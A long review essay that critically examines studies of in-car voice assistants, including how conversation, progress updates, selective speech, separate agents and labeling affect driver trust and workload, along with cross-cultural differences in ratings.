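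CARA also failed to deal adequately with about 35% of requests. Speech recognition errors, delays and interrupted internet connections caused some of the failures, and the app had only limited links to navigation and entertainment. Bond and colleagues take the favourable ratings as evidence that imperfect help can still make a good impression. But the scripted agent answered no questions, so it got none wrong. CARA could do far more but failed often, and these two differences may have offset each other when drivers judged how dependable it was.

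In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023) had 48 students use a simulated Level 3 vehicle with two small robots that announced upcoming events. One robot was always right, while the other got about a third of its information wrong, for example by placing an obstacle three miles ahead when it was a quarter of a mile away. Cognition-based trust averaged 4.75 for the accurate robot and 4.37 for the inaccurate one, a difference on the border of significance (p = 0.05). Affect-based trust was nearly the same for both, at 2.39 and 2.33.

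This is roughly the reverse of the CARA result. Accuracy seems to affect mainly cognition-based trust, and conversation mainly affect-based trust, although the evidence for accuracy is weak. In the robot paper, accuracy, the driver's mood and the combination of the two had no significant effect on the full affect-based score. The paper's title suggests that accuracy does affect this kind of trust, but its claim is about accuracy combined with mood and rests on a single statement about "emotional investment" in the relationship.

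### Steadier driving without a measure of workload

When participants ranked the three drives, 25 of 39 put CARA first, 12 (nearly a third) preferred having no agent, and two chose the scripted agent. Only three of 38 ranked CARA last. Seventeen ranked the scripted agent last, so sympathy without conversation had little appeal.

Driving was also steadier with CARA. The spread in lane position was 0.21, compared with 0.25 in each of the other conditions. Forward acceleration and braking varied less (3.66, against 4.13 with the scripted agent and 4.30 with no agent), and so did sideways acceleration (0.76, against 0.87 and 0.97). Variation in steering torque did not differ significantly between any two conditions.

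Bond and colleagues had expected conversation to distract drivers. They suggest that it didn't because drivers could manage their cognitive load by choosing undemanding moments to talk. That is possible, but the study didn't test this explanation, since it included no workload questionnaire or detection response task.

The steadier lane position could even be a bad sign, since Strayer's team reported that drivers vary their lane position less when they are cognitively distracted. Smoother acceleration may mean that a driver anticipated an event or braked too gently for it. Reaction times to the jaywalking child would help separate these explanations, but the driving measures covered only speed, acceleration, jerk, steering torque and lane position.

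A few participants never spoke to CARA, and the rest could stay quiet whenever the road was difficult. The driving results therefore apply to drivers who have a talkative assistant available, not to drivers who have to hold a conversation or whose assistant starts talking unprompted.

The table's ten comparisons are another reason for caution, because a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The result for affect-based trust meets that threshold, but those for competence and animacy don't. The three driving results are stronger and would remain significant after a similar correction for the 21 driving measures the team analysed. The paper's discussion also lists a more positive mood after driving with CARA as a finding, although the difference missed the paper's own corrected threshold.

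Participants recruited on and near campus were 24 years old on average. None reported previously using ChatGPT's voice feature while driving. Some of their enthusiasm may have been for the novelty, and researchers can't separate that from lasting trust after one 15-minute drive.

### The voice, the driving system and the maker

CARA could not see the road, but the operator played a sympathetic remark right after each event, as though CARA had seen it. Some drivers seem to have thought it knew things it didn't. They asked it why the car behind was honking and whether they could overtake the vehicle in front. Of the 251 questions, requests and comments outside the exchanges about the scripted remarks, 19 sought driving guidance of this sort.

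Hardin argues that this mistake could be built into automated vehicles. If a passenger asks why the car braked, the assistant may answer for a driving system whose reasons it cannot access. Hardin compares the assistant to another passenger commenting on the car's behaviour, but one who speaks with the vehicle's authority. A closer connection would let the assistant use some of the driving system's own explanations, such as a map of the parts of a camera image that influenced the system, but nobody has yet demonstrated this with a human-like assistant. In the closest arrangement, the assistant would be part of the driving system.

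Hardin worries that people will depend on an assistant that only appears to understand the driving, and feel betrayed when they find out. The position paper doesn't measure this risk, but it proposes a test. Researchers would build assistants with different degrees of connection to the driving system, tell some participants during the drive how much information the assistant has, and compare trust and perceived risk before and after.

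Connecting the assistant more closely to the driving system would make its answers more accurate but would create another danger. If a passenger complained that the car was too cautious, the assistant might pass the complaint on, and the car might start cutting off other traffic.

Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that one voice may give navigation advice, explain hazards and help control the car, and that a general trust rating may hide differences in trust between these tasks. A driver may be happy to accept a route but unwilling to let the car handle a difficult manoeuvre. Trust in the advice might also spread to the driving, but Feng treats this as something to investigate, not as an established effect of fluent speech.

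Even when a questionnaire names what is being trusted, it can be unclear what participants rated. Zieger and colleagues describe their participants' ratings as trust in the Level 3 vehicle system, but the affect-based statements they quote are about "the agent". A student who liked the robot but distrusted the steering would have had no clear way to express both.

### Would separate voices help?

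One apparent solution is to give each system its own voice, so that a driver can distrust the steering and still trust the music recommendations. *Beyond the Halo* (Torggler, Edwards and Wintersberger, 2022) tested this idea, and *Team at Your Service* (Wintersberger, 2023), a journal article based on the same work, describes the experiment. Participants supervised a Level 2 vehicle while they read and talked to independent agents that represented different systems in the car. If separate voices worked, participants should have matched their trust more closely to each system.

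Hardin describes using one agent for the driving system and another for infotainment. This separation made no clear difference to scores on the trust scales, how participants monitored the road or how they drove. Because trust did not differ significantly, Hardin concludes that separation probably won't be enough by itself.

But Wintersberger also reports that participants were already good at telling the systems apart. Earlier studies had suggested that drivers find this hard, and the separate agents were meant to help. If these participants rarely confused the systems to begin with, the experiment can't show whether separate voices would help people who do. Supervising the car may also have kept participants aware of the driving system. A passenger who never has to watch the road might find it harder to tell the systems apart.

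Participants based both their situational and their general trust ratings mainly on the driving automation. A researcher who gives a trust questionnaire in an automated car and reports the result as trust in the assistant may therefore have measured mostly trust in the automation. This confusion can't arise in a car without automation, as in the CARA study.

*Embodied Conversational Agent Teams for Trust Calibration in Automated Vehicles* (Premstaller, Kotsios and Wintersberger, 2023) continued the idea with agents that have bodies, arranged like a company hierarchy or a spaceship crew. *Beyond Voice Assistants* cites this work in support of different agents, with different levels of trust, for driving, infotainment and maintenance. However, participants in the 2023 study judged comic strips, so their answers can show which arrangement made sense to them, but not whether it would lead them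 to trust each system as much as it deserves in a moving car.

### Does calling an AI "trustworthy" change anything?

Companies and legislators often speak of "trustworthy AI", a phrase that, like a human-sounding voice, might lead people to treat software as if it had intentions. Some philosophers object that trust requires goodwill or moral sensitivity, which machines lack. They argue that software can only be reliable, and that people should place their trust in the humans who develop it. Lee and See's definition of trust does not require goodwill, so researchers can apply it to machines.

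In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested whether the choice of word matters to users. They randomly assigned 478 people online to read a short text about either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Everyone then read three stories about AI that helps with planning, parking or steering. Only the label and related words differed between the two groups. Participants then answered eight general questions about automotive AI on a five-point scale.

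Labeling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" had no significant effect on how much people held it accountable (3.47 versus 3.53) or blamed it (3.50 versus 3.52), or on how confident they would feel driving or learning to drive with it. The label also had no significant effect on answers to the general questions about usefulness, competence, misuse of information, trust that the AI would serve the person's interests, overall attitude or intention to use it.

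Two answers did change. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that learning to use it would be easy (p = 0.048) and that automotive AI technologies "care about our well-being" (p = 0.003). With eight questions, the result for ease of use could well be due to chance. The result for caring is stronger, but Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that participants may have repeated what they had just read, since the description of trustworthy AI said that it "should care about ethical norms".

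The statement about caring refers to the software, but it closely resembles one in Körber's questionnaire which says that the developers take the user's well-being seriously. A person can sensibly believe that a company cares about its customers and that its software cares about nothing, or that the software works well and the company mainly wants to sell subscriptions. If the label does make people attribute care to the software, they are attributing it where it makes the least sense.

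Dorsch and Deroy conclude that the industry could speak of reliability without losing acceptance. This fits their results, since the more human word did not make people more eager to use the technology. But nobody in the study heard a voice or used an assistant, so the results don't show whether a human-like way of speaking would have as little effect.

### Engaging company or unearned trust?

Human-like speech may help drivers to stay involved. *Conversational Voice Agents are Preferred and Lead to Better Driving Performance* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared conversational with purely informative speech, and voice agents with robots, in a simulated car that sometimes needed the driver to take over. The 24 young drivers generally preferred the conversational agents, and with them drove more slowly and kept a steadier lane position after taking over. They gave the robots higher trust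 scores than the voice agents, but didn't prefer the robots because they were visually distracting.

The CARA, robot and conversational-speech studies share an author, Myounghoon Jeon, and all used simulators. Independent studies on real roads would make the case for conversation more convincing.

The opposing worry is that friendliness leads people to trust an assistant more than its performance justifies. Hardin cites a review in which human-like agents increased over-reliance on driving automation, and Wang and colleagues warn of the same danger. Feng adds that a good conversation after a driving failure could restore a person's acceptance of the car before its driving improves.

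Adding human features does not always make an assistant more persuasive. *Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* reports an experiment with 84 people in which the agent in an automated vehicle called drivers by name, expressed emotions, did both or did neither. The researchers expected each feature alone to increase trust, but the combination to have adverse effects. People who got both were more likely to perceive the vehicle as having a mind capable of experience.

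Whether affect-based trust is unearned depends on what the driver uses it for. A driver who wanted company and enjoyed CARA's jokes got what they wanted, but the jokes are no evidence that it is safe to overtake. The CARA scores are somewhat reassuring, because drivers did not rate CARA as much more dependable than the scripted agent. The scores do not show whether cognition-based trust would have been lower without the friendly conversation, after so many failed requests.

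To find out, researchers would need to vary friendliness and accuracy separately. Some drivers would get a friendly assistant and others a businesslike one, and within each group some would get correct answers while others would often get wrong ones. Drivers' actions would matter more than their ratings. If drivers checked a wrong charging stop less often when a friendly voice suggested it, the friendliness would be harmful. A higher affect-based trust score would mean mainly that they enjoyed the conversation if they checked equally often with both voices.

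## Do progress reports and explanations change trust and workload?

An in-car assistant can talk to explain what it is doing, as well as to be good company. If it works silently for 45 seconds, the driver can't notice halfway through that it has picked the wrong place called Bergheim. If it reports each step, it is more transparent, but the driver has more to listen to while steering. Designers therefore expect greater transparency to take more of the driver's attention.

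Explanations don't necessarily add to workload. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* argues that long explanations take effort to process, but that an explanation can also save people from guessing, for instance about what has gone wrong on the road ahead.

Experiments in other fields mostly don't show the expected rise in workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical work and found that more transparency raised workload in only two. In one, people's eyes rested on the displays for longer at a time. In the other, NASA-TLX scores rose mainly because of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra text participants had to read. The other workload results showed no change or a reduction.

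However, about half of those experiments were military, and only two involved cars. Participants had to watch a machine, supervise it or check its proposals, so information about the machine helped them with their main task. A report about a charging station doesn't help a driver with the main task of driving.

### Silence or an update every five seconds

Kirmayr and colleagues, who work at BMW and at universities in Munich and Augsburg, tested the trade-off with 45 employees of a car company. Each spent about an hour in a stationary car mock-up with a tablet on the centre console. The experiment combined three factors with two levels each (a 2×2×2 design), so everyone made eight requests:

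- **Feedback:** the assistant either stayed silent until its final answer or reported its plans and results along the way.
- **Duration:** the request took either 26 seconds and three steps or 45 seconds and six steps.
- **Driving:** participants either had nothing else to do or also kept a simulated car in its lane by clicking a mouse.

The shorter request was for a route with a food stop, and the longer one was for the trip to Mr Bergheim. Participants read each request aloud from the screen. Both versions of the assistant confirmed it with a click and a message that the assistant was planning. The silent version then waited 18 seconds on the shorter request and 33 seconds on the longer one before giving a detailed answer. The other version spoke and displayed an update every five seconds, then ended with a shorter summary. Both versions finished at the same time.

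Participants rated the assistant's speed after every request. They rated workload and user experience after every two requests, so each version had separate ratings with and without the driving task. They filled in the S-TIAS, the three-item trust questionnaire, once per version, after all four requests.

The table shows how ratings changed with updates. The average changes are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

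| Rating | Average change with updates | Published $d_z$ | $d_z$ calculated from $t$ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed (1 to 7) | +1.2 | 1.01 | 1.14 | < 0.001 |
| Risk handling (−3 to +3) | +0.7 | 0.60 | 0.58 | < 0.001 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | +0.3 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.042 |
| Workload, three subscales (0 to 100) | −4.4 | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.034 |
| Frustration alone (0 to 100) | −6.4 | −0.26 | −0.30 | 0.047 |

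The two columns of effect sizes should match, because when every participant tries both versions,

$$d_z = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For trust, the published t-value gives an effect size of $2.10/\sqrt{45} \approx 0.31$. The published 0.38 probably uses the spread between people instead of the spread of individual changes. This doesn't affect the p-values, but it does affect comparisons. In the published figures, the effect on trust is almost 50% larger than the effect on workload, while the recalculated effects are about equal.

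The effect on perceived speed is the most convincing. Participants rated the 45-second request with updates 4.97 for speed on average, compared with 4.10 for the 26-second request without updates. The evidence on trust and workload is weaker. Kirmayr and colleagues tested four main outcomes but did not correct for testing all four. If they had used the Holm method, as they did for some comparisons of speed, neither trust nor workload would have passed the 0.05 threshold.

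Workload fell with updates, although the team had predicted that they would raise it by giving the driver more to attend to. According to the paper, the drop came mainly from frustration, since mental demand and temporal demand did not change significantly. But the three subscales fell by an average of 4.4 points, or about 13 points in total, and frustration accounts for only 6.4 of those. The other two must therefore have fallen by about 3.4 points each on average, which the experiment may have been too small to detect.

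The mental part might have fallen because small updates were easier to follow than one long answer, as several participants said in interviews afterwards. One said, "It's the same information, but a complete dump is harder to absorb." Frustration is easier to explain, because people dislike waiting without knowing whether anything is happening. Participants could tell from the click and the planning message that the assistant had heard the request, but not that it had understood it.

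### Would the effects hold in traffic?

The experiment provides little evidence about driving in traffic because its driving task was so easy. Participants steered by clicking a mouse because the steering wheel in the mock-up didn't work, and no car braked in front of them. Reported workload was only slightly higher with the lane-keeping task than without it, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.053). Participants therefore probably had plenty of attention left for the updates, but a driver looking for a gap in traffic may not.

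All four outcomes were also ratings. The Gemini Live study showed that drivers can rate a conversation as effortless and still miss signals, so lower workload ratings don't establish that updates leave more attention for the road. The updates also appeared on the tablet every five seconds, and without eye tracking the study couldn't measure how often participants looked. Kirmayr and colleagues compare a long spoken answer to one long glance at a screen, and short updates to several brief glances, but they didn't test this comparison. Seven short messages could also keep a driver half-listening for the whole 45 seconds, whereas the silent version left the first 33 seconds free.

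The updates came at fixed times, whatever was happening in the driving task. Fixed timing matters more on a real road. *ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 2,734 occasions when a system spoke to drivers unprompted. Drivers were more stressed and less available to talk just before a junction or roundabout than when driving straight on in light traffic. An assistant that reported every five seconds would sometimes speak just as a driver approached a junction or roundabout.

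The scripted answers are a more serious problem for the trust result, because trust rose with updates even though the assistant was no more accurate. In both versions, it always found the right contact, the right email and a charger. Participants still rated it as more reliable when it gave updates (p = 0.033) and gave it higher ratings on the overall trust item (p = 0.020). Their confidence ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.194).

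Someone who hears each step has more evidence that the assistant is working properly, and may reasonably trust it more. But the main argument for transparency is that it helps people catch errors, and there were none in this study. If the assistant had announced the wrong Mr Bergheim after ten seconds, the updates might have let drivers correct it early, and trust might have fallen. The updates might also have made a wrong answer sound carefully checked. To find out, researchers would need to plant some errors and count how many participants noticed them with and without updates.

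Participants read out requests that named most of the steps in advance, so the updates mostly confirmed what they already expected. In real use, drivers often give incomplete or ambiguous requests, as Kirmayr, Stappen and André point out in *CAR-bench* (2026). An update would then tell the driver how the assistant had interpreted the request, which would be more useful but would also take more thought.

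Because participants rated trust only once per version, the study can't show whether updates mattered more during long requests or while driving. The participants also worked for a carmaker, so they may have been more patient with an in-car assistant than the company's customers would be, or more critical of it.

The experiment also didn't test a simple sign of progress, such as a tone or "working on it". Kirmayr and colleagues left this out because earlier research had shown that such signs make waiting feel shorter. They argue that updates need real content, citing a study in which giving a reason for a delay raised trust but merely announcing the delay did not. Their own data can't show whether content matters, because a simple signal might also have reduced frustration.

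A wordless signal would at least compete less with conversation. In *Visual Feedback for In-Car Voice Assistants*, 18 of 24 people in a laboratory preferred an assistant that used ambient coloured light to one with conventional visual feedback or none. This preference doesn't show whether the light would have raised trust or made waiting less frustrating.

### A car that doesn't comment on everything

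An assistant can comment on the journey without being asked, or it can say nothing. Hamid and colleagues studied this choice with 41 people aged 19 to 30, who rode as passengers in a fully automated car in virtual reality. Most had never been in an automated vehicle.

Each passenger experienced two policies for when the car's agent spoke. Under the first, it described every event immediately. Under the second, selective policy, it spoke immediately, spoke after 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Passengers watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone. The researchers had fixed the agent's behaviour for every event beforehand, so no AI made decisions during the ride. When the agent spoke about an event under both policies, passengers heard the same recording.

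Each passenger experienced all six kinds of event under both policies. After each event, the ride paused while passengers rated the communication from 1 to 7. The table shows average ratings, with the speak-every-time policy first and the selective policy second.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Interruption | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 5.29 → 4.63 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
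| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 5.05 → 4.71 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 4.29 → 4.98 | 3.56 → 2.44 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | 20 seconds later | 4.34 → 2.51 | 4.73 → 5.00 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Later arrival time | Counting task | 20 seconds later | 4.02 → 2.56 | 4.44 → 4.88 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
| Emergency vehicle | Counting task | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.56 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
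| Average | | | 3.71 → 2.14 | 4.95 → 4.96 | 4.51 → 3.71 |

The selective policy greatly reduced how interrupted people felt ($d_z$ = −1.07) and raised ratings of how appropriate the communication was from 4.50 to 5.09. But it lowered usefulness ($d_z$ = −1.17) and did not change average trust.

Some of these results follow almost automatically from the design, since a message that nobody hears can hardly interrupt anyone or be very useful. The results for delayed messages are more informative. Waiting 20 seconds reduced the feeling of interruption by about 1.5 to 1.8 points without a significant loss of usefulness. One passenger was comfortable with a delay, "but not with losing the update completely."

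The emergency vehicle event is an unplanned check on the ratings, because passengers heard the same message at the same moment under both policies. Their ratings should have been the same, but they found the message 0.56 points more interrupting under the selective policy (p = 0.036). A voice may stand out more in a quieter ride, or the difference may be chance. Either way, it is harder to attribute a half-point difference for any other event to the agent's behaviour at that moment.

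The trust averages were nearly identical, but the differences for individual events went in opposite directions. Trust was 0.66 points lower when the agent said nothing about a pedestrian crossing than when it spoke, but 0.69 points higher when it said nothing about a mild slowdown. Neither difference was significant on its own, but the policy's effect on trust varied significantly with the importance of the event and with the passenger's activity.

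Each event came with only one activity and one selective response, so the effects of event, activity and response can't be separated. Passengers may have wanted to hear about the pedestrian because a person was at risk, or because they were watching the road and wanted to know that the car had detected the pedestrian too. Researchers would have to try speech, delay and silence for each event to find out.

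### What silence means to different passengers

The interviews help explain why silence sometimes lowered trust and sometimes raised it. Passengers could interpret silence about the same event in different ways. Some took it as restraint and saw no need for comments on things that were, in one person's words, "already obvious from the windshield." Others took it as a sign that the car might have missed something. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

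People's views seem to depend heavily on how much they already trusted automated vehicles. For the three silent events, prior trust correlated at 0.79 with the change in trust from the speak-every-time policy to the selective one, at 0.78 with the change in appropriateness, and at 0.71 with the change in usefulness. Over all six events, the correlation with the change in trust was 0.72.

A rough calculation shows how large that relationship is. The confidence interval for the average change in trust implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the standard deviation of prior trust was 1.42. For each additional point of prior trust, the expected change is therefore

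$$0.72 \times \frac{1.5}{1.42} \approx 0.76$$

Prior trust averaged 3.51. A passenger who started at 5 would be expected to trust the selective agent's decisions about 1.1 points more than those of the agent that always spoke, and one who started at 2 about 1.1 points less. These differences cancel out in the average, so "no effect on trust" is accurate for the group as a whole but not for most of the passengers.

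These correlations are surprisingly high, because a change score contains the errors of two ratings, which usually weakens its correlation with anything else. It would be good to see another team repeat the result. It is somewhat more believable because prior trust had no significant relationship with any of the changes for the emergency vehicle, which the agent announced immediately under both policies.

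Prior trust was also not significantly related to changes in how interrupted passengers felt. Trusting and distrusting passengers both seem to feel interrupted by speech but disagree about whether the interruption is worth it.

### Wider pupils without speech

The headset also recorded pupil size, but Hamid and colleagues analysed it only for the two events when passengers were watching the road. The selective agent was silent during both. During the pedestrian crossing, passengers' pupils widened by an average of 0.16 mm when the agent said nothing and narrowed by 0.06 mm when it spoke. In the work zone, they widened by 0.26 mm without speech and 0.17 mm with it. The difference was significant in both events.

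Hamid and colleagues cautiously conclude that passengers were still responding to events that nobody described to them, and the data support this. But pupils also widen with mental effort, and one of the earlier reviews summarised by van de Merwe and colleagues treated pupil diameter as possible evidence that transparency increases effort. If pupil size also reflects effort here, passengers made more effort when events were not described, perhaps because they had to work out for themselves whether the car had detected the pedestrian. This would be the opposite of the expected trade-off.

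Unease could also have widened people's pupils, which respond to arousal as well as to thought. Or the spoken message may have changed where people looked, which would affect pupil size because some parts of the virtual scene were brighter than others. The study had no workload questionnaire, so there are no ratings to help choose between these explanations. The pupil data do show that an assistant can be less interrupting without being less demanding.

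### Why did trust rise in one study and not in the other?

Updates raised trust in the car mock-up, while additional speech made no difference to trust in the automated car. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the speech served different purposes and the trust questions were about different things.

| | Progress updates | Selective speech |
|---|---|---|
| Person's role | Driver, with a simple lane-keeping task half the time | Passenger |
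| Who starts the exchange | The person, with a request | The agent |
| Subject of the speech | Hidden steps in the assistant's work | Events on the journey, some of them in plain view |
| Main trust question | The assistant as a whole | The decision to speak, wait or stay silent |
| Difference in trust | +0.3 points with updates | +0.01 points with selective speech |

A driver who has asked for a route is waiting for an answer and so welcomes an update, but a passenger watching a video hasn't asked for anything. The driver also can't know that the assistant has found an email unless it reports this, whereas a passenger who is watching the road can see the pedestrian and feel the car brake.

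The questions differ just as much. A passenger may think the agent should have mentioned a pedestrian but still trust the car to stop for one. That passenger would give a low rating in the study by Hamid and colleagues, but might not give one on a questionnaire about the car. Similarly, a person who thinks an assistant talks too much can still trust it completely to find the right address.

After each set of rides, passengers also answered three more general questions, about confidence, reliability and trustworthiness. The S-TIAS covers the same three topics, so these answers are more comparable to those in the BMW experiment. Passengers' ratings averaged 4.66 for the agent that always spoke and 5.08 for the selective one. This 0.42-point increase is larger than the 0.3 points that Kirmayr and colleagues found, but unlike theirs it was not significant (p = 0.177), because passengers' reactions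 varied much more. The standard deviation of the individual changes was about 2 points, compared with about 1 point in the BMW experiment.

The passenger study therefore doesn't show that selective speech leaves trust unchanged. On the general questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.20 points to a gain of 1.05. On the question asked after each event, it runs from −0.46 to 0.49, which includes effects in either direction as large as the one in the BMW experiment.

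Another experiment with passengers suggests that speech raises trust when it gives people information they lack. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, showed 35 people, 12 of them blind or visually impaired, online videos of a ride in a fully automated car. In one video, the car gave only safety-relevant signals. In a second, it also described its manoeuvres and the journey's progress, for example that it had stopped at an accident and was waiting for the other lane to clear. A third added descriptions of sights along the way and the surroundings at the destination.

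Trust rose from the first video to the second and then levelled off, which is consistent with the passengers' complaints about comments that stated the obvious. An explanation of why the car has stopped is relevant to whether passengers should trust it, unlike a comment about a famous statue.

### Letting people ask for more

Participants in both sets of interviews suggested letting people choose how much explanation they get. Several of Kirmayr and colleagues' participants wanted to be able to mute the assistant, particularly when music was playing or someone else was in the car. Many expected to need less detail once the assistant had proved reliable, but still wanted it to check with them before doing anything where a mistake could be serious, such as choosing a contact. They were much less concerned about its choice of a McDonald's. Some of the passengers in virtual reality proposed a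 short acknowledgement of important events, with the details later or not at all.

People made these predictions after using an assistant for an hour at most. Nobody in either study used an assistant that grew quieter over time. People may also forget to ask for more detail on the rare occasion when they need it.

*The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (2022) reports an earlier experiment that did test explanations on request. Researchers at Virginia Tech had 25 students use a simulated car that sometimes asked them to take over. A small robot either explained each event in full or gave only the basic message, such as "Please take over", and added more if the driver said "more information". Everything the robot said was true for 13 of the students, but only 60% was true for the other 12.

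The students asked for more on fewer than 20% of the occasions when they could, and 84% preferred the robot that explained everything unprompted. One said that asking took too much time. Physical demand was slightly higher with the on-request robot, at 23.0 compared with 18.8 out of 100 (p = 0.02). The researchers attribute this to the extra interaction, but the students rarely asked for anything. Everyone also used the on-request robot second, so tiredness could explain the difference too.

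Neither the amount of explanation nor the robot's accuracy significantly affected trust, which the researchers measured with the 12-statement Jian scale. It is worrying that accuracy had no significant effect, because two-fifths of what the less accurate robot said was wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers suggest that high initial trust or the robot's explanations may have reduced the effect of its errors. In the workload ratings, wrong information increased students' effort more than additional information did. Effort averaged 41.0 with the less accurate robot and 26.4 with the accurate one (p = 0.03), perhaps because students had to reconcile what they heard with what they saw.

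More explanation can also make an assistant seem slower. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a simulator study with 30 people, drivers thought an agent that explained only on request responded faster and was more natural to talk to than one that gave the reason every time. In the BMW experiment, by contrast, the assistant that said more seemed faster, probably because its progress updates filled a wait that the driver had to sit through anyway, whereas an explanation attached to a warning makes the warning longer.

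Another approach is to adjust the assistant to each driver automatically. Susak and colleagues had 19 people drive the same virtual route repeatedly while an assistant suggested an unprompted route change. After each drive, participants rated mental demand, predictability and usefulness. An algorithm used the ratings to change how loudly the assistant spoke, how visible its signals were and, in one of two conditions, how much it did without asking. Over successive drives, ratings of mental demand fell, while ratings of predictability and usefulness rose.

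Practice may explain part of that improvement, because the scenario stayed the same and the algorithm ran in both conditions. A driver who has heard the same suggestion several times will find it more predictable even if the assistant has not changed. A comparison group with a fixed assistant would show how much the adjustments contributed.

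## Why do ratings vary between people and driving situations?

Suppose two drivers hear the same correct answer about Mr Bergheim, and one rates their trust in the assistant at 6 out of 7 and the other at 4. The first driver may really trust it more. Or they may trust it equally, but the second driver avoids high numbers on any questionnaire. Either of them may also have misread the question or still have been annoyed about a parking ticket. As a rough model,

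$$\text{rating} = \text{attitude} + \text{habit} + \text{noise}$$

where attitude is the trust or effort that researchers want to measure and habit is the person's usual way of using a scale. Noise is whatever would come out differently if the same person answered again in the same circumstances.

Averaging several ratings from the same driver reduces random variation but doesn't remove the driver's rating habits, because someone who ticks high numbers today will probably do so tomorrow. These habits largely cancel out when the same driver rates two versions of an assistant, but not when researchers compare older drivers with younger ones, or German drivers with Chinese drivers.

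The passenger study by Hamid and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the noise. On both rides, passengers heard the same message about an emergency vehicle at the same moment. Their two trust ratings still differed, and the published effect size implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If both ratings were equally noisy, the error in each had a standard deviation of

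$$\frac{1.2}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.9$$

That is probably an overestimate, because the agent behaved differently during the rest of each ride, which may have changed how passengers felt. The amount of noise also depends on the question. When passengers rated how appropriate the same message was, the published figures imply that only three of the 41 changed their rating, each by one point. People may find it easier to judge whether a message was appropriate than how much they trusted the decision to give it.

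### Age, experience and prior trust

In the same study, passengers' prior trust in automated vehicles correlated at 0.72 with how much their trust changed between the talkative agent and the selective one. Squaring this gives 0.52, so prior trust accounts for about half of the variation in those changes. A habit of giving high ratings can't easily explain the correlation, because it would raise the ratings of both agents and leave the difference between them the same.

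Age, gender and experience with automated vehicles were not significantly related to passengers' preferences between the agents. But all the passengers were between 19 and 30, so the result doesn't apply to older people. Only eight of the 41 had any experience with automated vehicles, and a comparison of eight people with 33 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large.

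Age can affect ratings because people of different ages have different experiences with the same product. *Driving across Markets* describes three studies in which people used an in-car interface to start navigation, play a song or call a contact. Experimenters scored how much trouble each participant had, from 1 (no problem) to 5 (needed help). The scores varied significantly with age in two of the studies. If older and younger drivers rate such an interface differently, part of the difference may therefore reflect how much trouble they had using it.

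How people drive also affects how they want a self-driving car to drive. *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars* (Tolbert and Nojoumian, 2026) surveyed 157 people in the United States, Germany and Panama. Respondents generally wanted a self-driving car to drive more cautiously than they did, but those who trusted AI more were content with a style like their own. But respondents may not know their own style very well. The paper cites a simulator study by Basu and colleagues in which people preferred a style that they thought was their own but was much more cautious than how they drove.

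### Comparing countries

Carmakers sell similar systems around the world and want to know whether a low score in one country means drivers there need a different product. In *What If Your Car Would Care?* (2020), Braun, Li and colleagues developed and tested their ideas for emotion-aware cars with both Chinese and German users, because manufacturers have to stay flexible for culturally different regions.

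Attitudes to automation seem to differ between countries. Tolbert and Nojoumian cite a survey of over 5,000 people from 109 countries, in which respondents from more developed countries were more worried about automated driving. They also cite a 2020 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, in which about half the respondents in most of the six countries expected self-driving cars to be unsafe. Chinese respondents were more trusting and Indian respondents less so.

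The figures in *Driving across Markets* don't fit the conclusion that Chinese drivers give cars higher ratings. The table shows results from the first and last of the paper's three studies. Usability scores come from the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and dependability scores come from a subscale that runs from −3 to +3.

| | Germany | China | United States |
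|---|---|---|---|
| Average age, 2018–2019 | 54.0 | 35.5 | 39.5 |
| Usability, 2018–2019 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Average age, 2021–2022 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 50.7 |
| Usability, 2021–2022 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 71.7 |
| Dependability, 2021–2022 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Trouble with navigation, 2021–2022 (1 to 5) | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.20 |

Germany had the lowest usability score in the earlier study and the highest in the later one. The differences between countries in the earlier study could be due to chance, since each country had only 30 to 36 participants. The 12-point gap between Germany and China in the later study is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the German participants in the later study were 14 years younger on average than those in the earlier one, so the rise in Germany's score may be partly due to age rather than better design.

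The last row of the table compares German and Chinese participants. In 2021–2022, experimenters recorded more trouble with navigation among the Germans, even after adjusting for age, yet the Germans rated the interface as more usable and dependable. In a 2020 study, by contrast, Chinese participants had more trouble with navigation (2.68, compared with 1.67) and rated the interface as less dependable (0.97, compared with 1.97). Trouble with navigation could explain the lower Chinese ratings in 2020 but not those in 2021–2022.

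Chinese participants may use the scale differently, or they may expect more because they compare the interface with those in other cars on sale in China. Higher expectations would be a real difference in attitude, which a carmaker should take seriously. The experimenters' scores aren't a perfect check, because experimenters in different countries may have differed on what counts as a minor error.

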